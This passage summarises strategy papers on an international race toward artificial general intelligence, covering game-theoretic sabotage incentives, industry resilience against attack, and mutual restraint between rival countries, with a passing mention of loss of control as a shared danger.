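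Without a deal, rivals might try to stop each other by force. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-round game in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the problem worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

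Some strategists want to make a race less dangerous rather than stop it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give a rival less reason to try one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is easier to achieve than restraint because each country can build it alone, but it does not protect against accidents in a country's own laboratories, where the incidents of 2026 began.
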